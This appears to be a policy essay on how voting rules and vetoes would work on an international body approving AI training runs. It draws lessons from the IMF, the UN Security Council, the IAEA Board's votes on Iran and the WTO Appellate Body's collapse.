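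As Leech recounts, when Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1943, American officials wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes, which would give their country, with 33 percent, a veto. John Maynard Keynes replied that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. He added that the gold-producing countries might use the rule against the United States, since any group with more than a fifth of the votes could block a decision. The Americans insisted because they did not trust the new institutions, and they got their veto. A government that distrusts an AI approval body might make the same demand, but if approving a training run took four-fifths of the votes, its rivals could block its runs more easily.

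The same arithmetic can be applied to larger boards:

| Voting rule | Fewest members who can stop a run | Share of voting combinations that approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must approve | 1 | 25% |
| Three members, majority approves | 2 | 50% |
| 35 members, 18 votes to approve | 18 | 50% |
| 35 members, 24 votes to approve | 12 | 2% |
| 35 members, 24 votes to reject | 24 | 98% |

The last two rows have the same members and the same number of votes, but changing the question from "approve?" to "reject?" raises the share of approvals from 2 to 98 percent. These percentages assume that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Real governments don't vote that way, so the percentages are not forecasts, and Coleman himself said that his analysis could not predict behavior on its own. Leech defends the assumption as a way to study the rule itself, because every member has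 the right to vote either way.

Two bodies with a similarly low power to act can give a single rival very different power to block a decision. Coleman found the UN Security Council "nearly immobilized" by its original rules, which required seven votes from eleven members, including all five permanent members. If abstentions count as refusals, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a decision, or 2.8 percent. That is slightly more than for the 35-member board that needs 24 votes. But a permanent member of the Council can stop a decision alone, whereas a hostile government on the larger board would need eleven partners. For an applicant worried about one particular rival, that rival's power to prevent action matters more than the body's power to act.

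### How vetoes add up

If k members each hold a veto, and each independently objects to a given run with probability p, the chance of approval is (1 − p)ᵏ, because all of them must consent. If each member objects to one run in ten, the chance of approval is 81 percent with two veto holders, 59 percent with five and about 21 percent with fifteen. With enough veto holders, the body may refuse most applications even though every member considers itself fairly permissive.

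Researchers have used similar reasoning about government programs that need many separate approvals. This reasoning made success seem so unlikely that they had to explain why any program succeeded. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reexamined the model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. The 10 percent used here also lacks an empirical basis, since no records show how often governments would refuse training runs.

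The assumption that members object independently is equally doubtful, because allies tend to object together. Standard measures of voting power treat every coalition as equally likely to form. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) gives more weight to coalitions whose members hold together well. In an extreme case, if fifteen members form three alliances of five, and each alliance always votes as one, there are only three independent vetoes. If each alliance has the same 10 percent chance of objecting, the chance of approval rises from 21 percent to 73 percent.

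This helps the average applicant but may do nothing for a rival. If a member reviews twenty runs in a year and refuses only the two submitted by its rival, its refusal rate is 10 percent, the same as that of an honest reviewer who finds fault with one run in ten. But the rival's chance of approval is zero. The average refusal rate therefore does not show whether a body is being used as a weapon.

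Alliances can also create vetoes that aren't in the treaty. Coleman noted that a coalition may raise or lower a body's power to act, depending on how strict the coalition's rules are. Suppose twelve allies on the 35-member board, which needs 24 votes to approve a run, agree to vote together and to support a run only if all twelve want to. Any one of them can now stop a run, although each formally has only one vote in 35. If the twelve decide by majority instead, six of them can still block a run, but when five or fewer oppose it, they have to vote for it with the rest.

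### Vetoes over restrictions and vetoes over approvals

Governments usually want a veto so that others cannot force something on them. A permanent member of the Security Council, for example, can veto sanctions it opposes. A veto over new AI restrictions protects a great power from its rivals in the same way. But if training runs need approval before they can begin, a veto lets a rival stop that power's projects.

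The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology to put under export controls, decides everything by consensus, so any member can veto new restrictions. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has impeded updates to the lists, and Wasil and colleagues point out that the other members could not easily expel it, because there is no formal procedure and some countries would object. The other members have still been able to impose new export controls outside the arrangement. A developer would have no similar way around an approval body's veto of its training run, because starting without consent would violate the treaty.

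A treaty can unintentionally turn a veto over new rules into a veto over the use of chips. In the basic design that Aarne and Petrie suggest for chip rules, a few major states must all sign any change. This protects each of them from rules it opposes, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block new safety rules. The chips' software expires after perhaps three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. If the states cannot agree on a new version and nobody extends the old one, the chips shut down. A state could therefore refuse to sign until the others made concessions. A government that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could gain even more by refusing, since only the other states' chips would shut down.

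Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some fraction of the signatories extend the existing rules. If one signature is enough, no single state can shut the system down, but a state that had agreed to tighter rules could secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If two of three signatories must sign, two can still block the third by refusing. They also mention an argument for keeping the veto, which is that AI research may endanger everyone and perhaps should proceed only with every major power's consent. This is the strongest reason to accept vetoes over approvals, but it holds only if states use them because of the danger, which the rule cannot ensure.

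Another proposal, for licences to operate individual chips, would require a licence from only one of several major states, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. Applying the same rule to training runs would almost eliminate blocking. If two states each objected independently to one run in ten, both would refuse only one run in a hundred. But each state could also license its own dangerous projects, and its rival's inspectors could not stop them.

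The MIRI draft gives the United States and China both kinds of veto. Its two-inspector rule is a veto over approvals. On Coleman's measures, the two countries together have a power to act of 1/4, and each has complete power to prevent. Their right to cancel pause orders is a veto over restrictions. The draft would therefore protect the United States from Chinese pressure through pause orders, but China could still withhold permission to start a run.

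Adding countries to the Executive Council would make this imbalance worse. Scher and colleagues allow the Council to expand, and new members would have the same veto. If each member independently vetoed one pause order in ten, 81 percent of orders would stand with two members, but only 59 percent with five. New members could also veto exemptions for projects such as medical AI. The inspectors who approve ordinary medium-sized runs would still come only from the United States and China, so new members would gain no direct power to delay those runs. But they would make it harder to halt one that began to look dangerous.

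### Whether retaliation would restrain blocking

Defenders of mutual vetoes can reply that neither country would gain by abusing its veto. If Chinese inspectors vetoed a safe American training run, American inspectors could veto the next Chinese one, and both governments would know this in advance.

Whether the threat of retaliation deters a government from blocking a rival's training run depends on how soon that government will need consent itself. For illustration, suppose a government gains 3 points by stopping a rival's run and loses 5 if one of its own is stopped. If it expects retaliation and is certain to apply next, blocking leaves it 2 points worse off. If there is only a 20 percent chance that it will apply, its expected loss falls to 1 point and blocking leaves it 2 points better off on average. The threat works best when both sides apply often, value their runs about equally and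 expect the arrangement to last.

They also have to tell abuse from honest refusals. If the two countries submit ten runs a year between them and honest inspectors refuse one in ten, the chance of at least one refusal during the year is 65 percent. If the applicant mistakes an honest refusal for a political one and retaliates, and the other side retaliates in turn, approvals could stop for both countries although neither meant to abuse the process. A government could avoid this by tolerating several doubtful refusals before retaliating, but that would also let a dishonest rival block several runs without retaliation.

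A freeze hurts one side more than the other. The country that is ahead keeps its lead in approved models, while the other loses its chance to catch up openly. A government that already wants AI development to stop would not see a freeze as a punishment, and a government training in secret would not either, since the process would hold back only its rival.

United Nations members had a long contest of this kind over admitting new states. Admission needed the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member could veto. Western governments withheld votes from Soviet allies, and the Soviet Union vetoed countries that the West supported. The International Court of Justice's *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948) held, by nine votes to six, that a member could not make its consent to one applicant depend on the admission of others. But the judges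 said that a member's actual reasons for voting were a matter of individual judgment and could not be controlled.

The bargaining continued after the ruling. In 1952 ten of the Council's eleven members voted to admit Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, and the Soviet delegate vetoed all five. He again offered to stop vetoing several Western-backed countries if the Council admitted five communist ones, TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* reported, but the Council refused.

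In December 1955 the General Assembly asked the Security Council to consider eighteen membership applications together. On December 13 China, whose seat then belonged to the Nationalist government on Taiwan, vetoed Mongolia. The Soviet Union responded by vetoing fifteen others, according to the United Nations account of the session. The next day it withdrew those vetoes and proposed admitting all the applicants except Mongolia and Japan, and those sixteen countries joined. The United States then proposed that Japan alone be admitted the following year, but the Soviet delegate objected that this would not promote agreement, according to the Security Council's record. Japan had received ten of eleven votes, but the dispute over Mongolia delayed its admission.

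Retaliation eventually produced a settlement here, because both sides had candidates they wanted admitted. The United States also held back its veto, abstaining on five applicants it opposed so as not to defeat the majority. Neither fact is very encouraging for AI. The deadlock had lasted for years, and a developer's chips could be outdated before a similar one ended. Governments also settled by accepting applicants they considered unqualified in exchange for getting others admitted. If Washington and Beijing traded approvals in the same way, each might let through a run that its own inspectors thought dangerous.

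A blocked government can also threaten to leave the treaty. Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when two powers would keep an AI agreement. The agreement is worth 1 to each power, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the power that defected first wins with probability w. Defecting is then worth W × (1 − d) × w, and the agreement holds while this is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, it holds as long as w is below about 74 percent.

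They built the model to study secret cheating, but it also suggests how much obstruction a government would tolerate before leaving. With the same W and d, a country with a 70 percent chance of winning would value a race at 0.945, so it would leave once blocking had removed about 6 percent of the agreement's value. A country with a 30 percent chance would value the race at 0.405 and tolerate losing almost 60 percent. The threat to leave therefore protects the leading country much better than the one behind. Fear of catastrophe weakens the threat for both, because it makes the treaty more attractive than a race and so gives other members more room to obstruct. If d were 50 percent, even the leader would stay until it had lost nearly half of the agreement's value.

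Retaliation fails most clearly against a member that has no training runs of its own to submit for approval. Belfield expects that if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training. On a 35-member board, perhaps two or three governments would regularly have a frontier run to submit. A member with no runs could vote against an American one every year, and the United States would have no application to reject in return. Retaliation might also be uneven between the United States and China. If China makes as little AI computing power as Chris McGuire estimates, it would have far fewer large runs for American inspectors to delay, although each might matter more to China.

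Members without training runs of their own would still want other things, such as chips, aid or access to the finished models. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a power to hold out if it forced the leading countries to share AI's benefits more fairly. For countries that now have almost no say over AI, this could be the main reason to want a seat on the board. An applicant could win their votes by offering them a share of the benefits or threatening to cut off their chips. The run might then be approved, but its safety would have had little to do with either the refusal or the approval.

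## Votes on political lines: the IAEA Board and Iran

Iran's nuclear program is one of the best-documented cases of governments voting on a rival's dangerous technology. The IAEA Board of Governors has voted on it repeatedly since 2005, with the United States and its allies on one side and, in recent years, Russia and China on the other. Iran's complaint is much the same as the one people already make about a future AI body. *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, calls the latest decision a "weaponization of nuclear oversight".

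### How inspectors report and the Board decides

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each of these countries signs a safeguards agreement that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none is used in weapons.

The IAEA's technical staff gather the evidence and its governing Board judges it. Under the IAEA statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance occurred, it must report the matter to the UN Security Council and call on the country to remedy it. The staff may not take instructions from any government, although the Director General works under the Board's authority.

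Each year the outgoing Board designates thirteen of the Board's 35 members. It picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and, for any of eight world regions with none of those ten, the region's most advanced country. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other twenty-two for two-year terms under regional quotas, such as five for Latin America and one for the Far East. An elected country cannot hold the same kind of seat twice in a row, but the Board can designate a country year after year, so the leading nuclear powers stay on the Board while most other governments rotate.

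Before the IAEA existed, governments were already quarrelling over who would dominate its Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the negotiations of 1955 and 1956, in which Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries and India's delegate warned that a few industrial states would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium, a major producer of nuclear raw material, thought producers deserved seats by right.

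The dispute over Board seats continues. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but the change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members and is still not in force, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute*. Twelve members cannot sit on the Board because they belong to no regional group, according to the VCDNP, the Vienna research center where Mayhew works. An AI treaty that reserved seats for the countries most advanced in AI would keep the United States and China on its board permanently, and other governments would probably object as India did.

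Each member has one vote. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need a simple majority of members "present and voting", and a member that abstains counts as not voting. If three members vote yes, two vote no and thirty abstain, the resolution passes. The budget and the appointment of the Director General need two-thirds of the votes cast. A member that owes two years' dues normally loses its vote. The quorum for a meeting is two-thirds of the members, or 24.

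### The first referral, 2005 and 2006

The IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance on September 24, 2005, after the agency had investigated the country for two and a half years. Langenbach explains that earlier resolutions had recorded breaches without using the word "non-compliance". The Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA: Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists Venezuela as the only vote against, and Russia, China, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa among those that abstained. The Board did not yet report Iran to the Security Council.

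The Board took that step on February 4, 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA: Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) lists Russia and China among the yes votes and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela as voting no.

The larger majority came from five governments that had abstained in September and now voted yes: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. Algeria and South Africa, the only other September abstainers still on the Board, abstained again. Ten seats had changed hands between the two votes, but this did not change the number of yes votes, because five supporters left the Board and five of the newcomers voted yes.

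The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's program and set up a channel for approving its nuclear purchases. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its commitments.

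### From the 2025 finding to the 2026 referral

Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of processed uranium at sites Iran had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 asking for an explanation. On May 31, 2025, the IAEA reported that three of four such sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

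On June 12 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and two members did not vote. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding (Jones 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). Iran responded by announcing a new uranium-enrichment site and better centrifuges at an existing one.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined in. IAEA inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors back into undamaged facilities, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

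The Board voted again on November 20, 2025, by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to cooperate fully and account for its enriched uranium. Niger replaced Burkina Faso as the third opponent. Iran then formally ended the Cairo Agreement, a plan made in September for resuming inspections at the damaged sites. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, so ending it had limited practical effect.

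A second war began on February 28, 2026. On June 10 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran provide complete information about its enriched uranium and immediate access to it. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) puts the missing stockpile at about 441 kilograms, enriched to 60 percent. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, which is a short technical step from 60 percent. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

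The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger again voted no. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

The referral has had little effect so far. The Security Council met on October 27, and Grossi urged Iran to grant access without delay, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in an interview that Gulf News carried.

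Reuters reports that in November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which it had never inspected (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Murphy reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026. Sanctions followed the 2006 referral because Russia and China were willing to allow them. By 2026, the Board's majority could still put Iran on the Council's agenda but could not prevent vetoes there.

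### Iran's case against the Board

Iran says the resolutions are political and that the reports they rest on do not support them. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board on June 12, 2025, that Western governments were using "so-called safeguards concerns" as a pretext for "narrow political agendas". In the statement, published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2025), he also said that the agency's report confirmed there was no evidence of non-compliance or of material being diverted to weapons.

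The finding of non-compliance came one day before the attack, which made the suspicion worse because the finding could easily look like preparation. But the attack was probably coming anyway. The US State Department had announced the day before the vote that it was withdrawing staff from the region, and President Trump had warned of strikes if talks with Iran failed.

Iran has a stronger argument about the votes since then. Two governments destroyed facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, and one of them, the United States, then sponsored resolutions condemning Iran because inspectors could not get in. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused the attackers of using the disruption they had caused "as a pretext". In November 2026 Najafi said that blaming Iran meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued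 military threats* (2026). Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran was under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

Russia and China support much of this. In a joint statement with Iran in June 2026, they called both the draft resolution and the Director General's reports on an earlier Security Council resolution political, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran, China, Russia Reject Western Resolution at IAEA Board Meeting* (2026). In September the three governments said the referral had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". A senior Russian diplomat called the resolution "disgraceful" (Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026)).

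Iranian officials also point to the size of the majority. After the referral, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, noted that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). His figure is correct, since twelve of the 35 members did not vote yes. But eight of those twelve abstained, knowing this would not stop the resolution.

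### The sponsors' case

Britain, France, Germany and the United States drafted the recent resolutions, and their argument begins with the uranium traces. In the June 2025 resolution, reproduced by Iran Watch, the IAEA Board (2025) said that Iran had cleaned up locations, impeded inspectors and repeatedly failed to give "technically credible explanations" for the traces. It also said that nobody had told the agency where the material or the contaminated equipment was now.

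The sponsors say they were patient. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a speech introducing the June 2026 resolution, says that the Board deliberated for years before its finding, then delayed the report to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course. The sponsors acknowledge that Iran faced "extenuating circumstances" after the bombing, but cite Grossi's view that it still cooperated far less than the law required and that it cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. By November 2026 they also cited him as saying that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

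The 2025 finding concerned failures going back to 2019, so the war cannot explain it. Iran's argument about the bombing applies only to the later resolutions, and only in part, because the old questions about the undeclared sites were still unanswered.

Najafi and the sponsors read the same report in opposite ways because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Iran says that nobody has shown it diverted material to a weapon. Grossi had concluded that he could neither rule out that undeclared nuclear material remained in Iran nor give assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful. Both can be true, because a safeguards agreement obliges a country to show inspectors what nuclear material it has. Iran can break the agreement by failing to account for that material, even if it never built a weapon. An AI developer that had to prove a training run safe would be in a similar position.

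### Testing the votes for politics

The recent votes follow alliances closely. Washington and its main allies have backed every resolution since 2022, while Russia and China have opposed them. But this pattern alone does not show that a finding was wrong. Iran's rivals would vote against it if it had plainly broken its agreement, and also if it had done nothing and they wanted to hurt it. Its friends might defend it in both cases. The votes of committed governments are therefore little evidence of Iran's guilt, which depends on where the uranium particles came from.

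Governments without a firm side are more informative. Three recent votes can be compared closely because the same 35 governments were probably on the Board for all of them, as membership normally changes only after the General Conference each September. Support rose from 19 in November 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8 and the same three countries kept voting no. Some governments seem to have lost patience as inspectors remained shut out, but American lobbying could have produced the same movement, and the tallies cannot show which it was.

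The trend over the years before that looks more political. Thirty members supported a resolution about the uranium traces in June 2022, as *IAEA Board Votes to Criticize Iran on Uranium Traces* reports, and 26 supported another that November, according to Crisis Group. Support had fallen to 20 by June 2024 (The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*) and to 19 by that November (The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*). Iran still had not answered the questions, so the case against it had not weakened. The resolutions differed and some seats rotated, but the fall in support, which favored Iran, is hard to explain by evidence alone.

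Russia and China both voted to refer Iran in 2006 and against referring it twenty years later, by which time relations between the great powers had changed at least as much as Iran's conduct. Of the eighteen governments that voted yes in 2006 and could vote again in June 2025, twelve voted yes again. Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and India abstained, and Russia and China voted no.

The IAEA Board has found only a handful of countries in non-compliance since the agency opened in 1957, so statistics are unlikely to show how much its votes depend on alliances rather than evidence. The Board also meets in private by default, and much of what outsiders know about recent votes comes from diplomats speaking anonymously.

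### South Korea and Egypt

A more direct test is how the Board treated countries on better terms with its Western members. Two such cases arose at about the same time as Iran's. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 percent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. That November the Board's chair issued a statement of "serious concern," but the Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

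In early 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed for years to declare nuclear material and small experiments with it. The Board again made no finding of noncompliance.

Both countries had broken their reporting duties, and both had close ties to Washington. On a strict reading, the rules used to condemn Iran applied to them too. But their experiments were tiny, and both governments helped inspectors clear up the record, while Iran had built large enrichment facilities and hidden much of its work for nearly two decades. Either the difference in seriousness or the difference in alliances could explain the milder treatment. Isolating the effect of alliances would require comparing Iran with an American ally that had hidden a program as large.

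If there was bias in these cases, it was leniency toward friends, since the Board did not have to invent an offense by Iran. The statute makes leniency easy because the Board must report non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so it can avoid the duty by not making a finding. It has also delayed reporting Iran after making a finding, for more than four months after the 2005 finding and for fifteen months after the 2025 one. A member of an AI body might likewise vote to approve an ally's dangerous training run, and the applicant, who is best placed to complain about a bad decision, would have no reason to.

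### India's vote in 2005

India is the best-known case of a government accused of voting under pressure. In July 2005 it reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that needed approval from the US Congress. That September, before the Board voted on Iran, Representative Tom Lantos told a hearing that India would "pay a very hefty price" for disregarding American concerns, according to Arab News' *US Lawmakers Say India Nuke Deal at Risk*. India then voted for the resolution on Iran.

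The pressure became more explicit before the 2006 vote. The American ambassador, David Mulford, said that the nuclear deal could "die in Congress" if India did not support the referral (CBS News' *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal*). The State Department said that Mulford was only expressing an opinion about Congress and that the vote was India's decision (Energy Daily). India's government rejected any link between the deal and the vote and said it would make its own judgment (RFE/RL's *India Says It Will Pursue Own Path On Iran Nuclear Issue*, 2006), and it voted yes again.

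A year later, Stephen Rademaker, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told an audience in New Delhi that both votes "were coerced" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2007). The embassy disputed the report. According to Varadarajan (2007), who republished his newspaper's rebuttal, Mulford replied that Rademaker was "not a U.S. official", which was true but did not address his claim.

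Indian officials gave a different account. According to the Arms Control Association, they still opposed sending Iran to the Security Council in 2005 and said Iran had a right to peaceful nuclear energy. IDSA's *Vote at IAEA Not Anti-Iranian But Pro-India*, from an Indian defense institute, argues that India helped soften the text and gain time, and could not credibly abstain on a compromise it had worked for. India also had its own reasons not to want another nuclear-armed state nearby.

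Rademaker was in a position to know, and the threats are on public record, so American pressure very probably influenced India. But it did not decide either result, because the resolutions would have passed by 21 to 2 and 26 to 4 even if India had voted no. Washington gained the support of a leading developing country that had been friendly to Iran, which made the majority look less like a Western bloc.

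Iran also lobbies other governments. Before the November 2024 vote, its foreign minister phoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan and asked them to block the resolution (Iran International). None of the six supported the finding of non-compliance the following June, though most might have withheld their support even without the calls.

### The same votes under a stricter rule

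The sponsors won all six votes comfortably because abstentions did not count. If they had needed support from two-thirds of the Board's full membership, or 24 votes, they would have lost five of the six.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes votes as a share of votes cast | Result if 24 yes votes were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 96% | Fails by 2 |
| February 4, 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 90% | Passes |
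| June 12, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | Fails by 5 |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 86% | Fails by 5 |
| June 10, 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 88% | Fails by 3 |
| September 9, 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | Fails by 1 |

Even the September 2026 referral would have failed by one vote, and the member that had not paid its dues could have decided it. A November 2009 resolution, which had 25 yes votes according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Vote in Favour of IAEA* (2009), would still have passed, as would the two from 2022. All six resolutions would have passed under a less strict rule that required two-thirds of the votes cast.

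Some governments would have voted differently under another rule. When a resolution will pass anyway, abstaining is an easy way to stay on good terms with both sides. If 24 yes votes had been needed, an abstention would have had the same effect as a no vote, and the sponsors would have pressed undecided governments harder.

If every member that withheld support in June 2025 had walked out, at most 21 would have remained, too few for the quorum the Board needs to vote. The same was possible in September 2005, November 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that most of the abstainers were content to let the resolutions pass without endorsing them. The drafters of an AI treaty should still consider the quorum rule, because a minority could use it to block a vote it would lose.

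### What carries over to an AI approval body

The United States and its allies won all of these votes. On a board that copied the IAEA's membership and voting rules, a Chinese developer would have more reason to fear a hostile majority than an American developer would.

The American position would be much weaker under a rule that required 24 votes to approve a training run. In November 2025, sixteen members did not support the resolution that Washington had sponsored, including one that cast no vote. If the same governments withheld support from an American application, they would block it with four members to spare. They may feel differently about an American laboratory than about Iran, but many of them prefer not to take sides between great powers, and they could block the run just by abstaining.

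The largest difference is that the IAEA Board judges whether a country has kept its promises, while an AI approval body would decide whether a project could begin. Iran never needed the Board's consent to enrich uranium, and it continued through years of critical resolutions until bombing halted the work. When the Board cannot agree, the accused country carries on, but an AI developer whose application was stuck would have to wait. A voting rule that makes decisions difficult would therefore protect a country like Iran but harm an AI developer seeking approval.

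The IAEA has a small approval power. When a member asks for help with a nuclear project, the Board decides whether to approve it, and the statute lists what the Board must consider, including the project's usefulness, funding and safety. The agency may examine a facility's design only to check whether it has a military use, whether it protects health and safety, and whether inspectors could monitor it. The statute also forbids political conditions on assistance if they conflict with the statute. These limits could be useful in an AI treaty, but they apply to countries that want the agency's help, and the votes on Iran did not test them.

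Inspectors in Iran could take samples from a building and analyze them, and Board members still disagreed about what the results meant. Members of an AI body would also have to argue about what a model that had not yet been trained might do, which leaves far more room for honest disagreement and for pretexts.

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) concludes from Iran's case that an international inspectorate can give governments valuable information they would struggle to get otherwise. He adds that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, so enforcement depends on what the major powers want. A change of leadership in one of them can undo an agreement, as happened when the United States left the 2015 deal. The votes of 2025 and 2026, held after he wrote, support his view. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that a hostile board could do less damage than applicants fear unless powerful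 states were willing to enforce its refusals. Without that enforcement, a board would be just as weak against a developer that ignored a justified refusal.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, supports the idea of an IAEA for AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he says it would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He thinks the IAEA largely had the nuclear equivalent of both and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He concludes that such a body may be necessary but would not be enough.

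His point about credibility now looks too optimistic. Iran, Russia and China have attacked the agency's reports as well as the Board's votes, so giving decisions to technical staff would not end accusations of bias and might even direct more of them at the staff. Iran's responses to the Board also suggest that a government that feels unfairly judged can retaliate by shutting inspectors out.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can track large enrichment plants much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. He expects AI inspectors to have similar trouble telling whether a company has quietly switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, to give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds. If he is right,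 a body that could only judge violations afterwards, as the IAEA Board does, would often act too late. This is a reason to require consent before training, even though that requirement would give rivals a power over each other's projects that the Board never had over Iran's.

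## Blocked appointments: the WTO Appellate Body

The United States shut down the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking all appointments to its empty seats. It could do this alone, whereas on the IAEA Board it needed other governments' votes to get its way.

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three experts chosen for that case hears the dispute and issues a report. Either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seats for seven judges. It became unable to hear appeals in December 2019, and its last judge left in late 2020.

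### How the seats emptied

Three of the seven judges hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all WTO members, appoints judges for four years and can reappoint each of them once. It acts by consensus, so a proposal passes unless a government at the meeting formally objects. Indifferent members therefore cannot hold up an appointment by accident, but any single member can block one by objecting.

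The treaty on disputes also provides that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise". Bhatia (2018), who then chaired the Appellate Body, cited this duty in a speech when three seats were empty. The duty falls on all WTO members together, and the treaty names nobody else to make the appointment if they fail. The prevailing view, which the United States shares, is that filling a vacancy requires consensus, though the law firm Steptoe mentions a minority view that it does not.

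In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American judge Washington had put forward, and another American took the seat. In May 2016 the administration went further and vetoed a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to the reasoning in appeals he had helped to decide. The journalist Raghavan wrote in *WTO's first priority is restoring credibility of DSU, AB* (2016) that the American statements had damaged the credibility of the dispute system. Any judge who hoped for a second term now knew that Washington might block it over a ruling it disliked. Still, WTO members filled the vacant seats later that year, so the veto removed a judge without weakening the tribunal.

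The general block began in 2017, under President Trump. American officials had previously objected to particular judges, but now they refused to let the selection process begin, so they no longer had to find fault with individual candidates.

| Date | Event | Judges left | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | All seats are full | 7 | 35 |
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ends | 6 | 20 |
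| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns | 5 | 10 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Servansing's first term ends and the US refuses a second | 3 | 1 |
| December 2019 | Two more terms end | 1 | 0 |
| Late 2020 | The last term ends | 0 | 0 |

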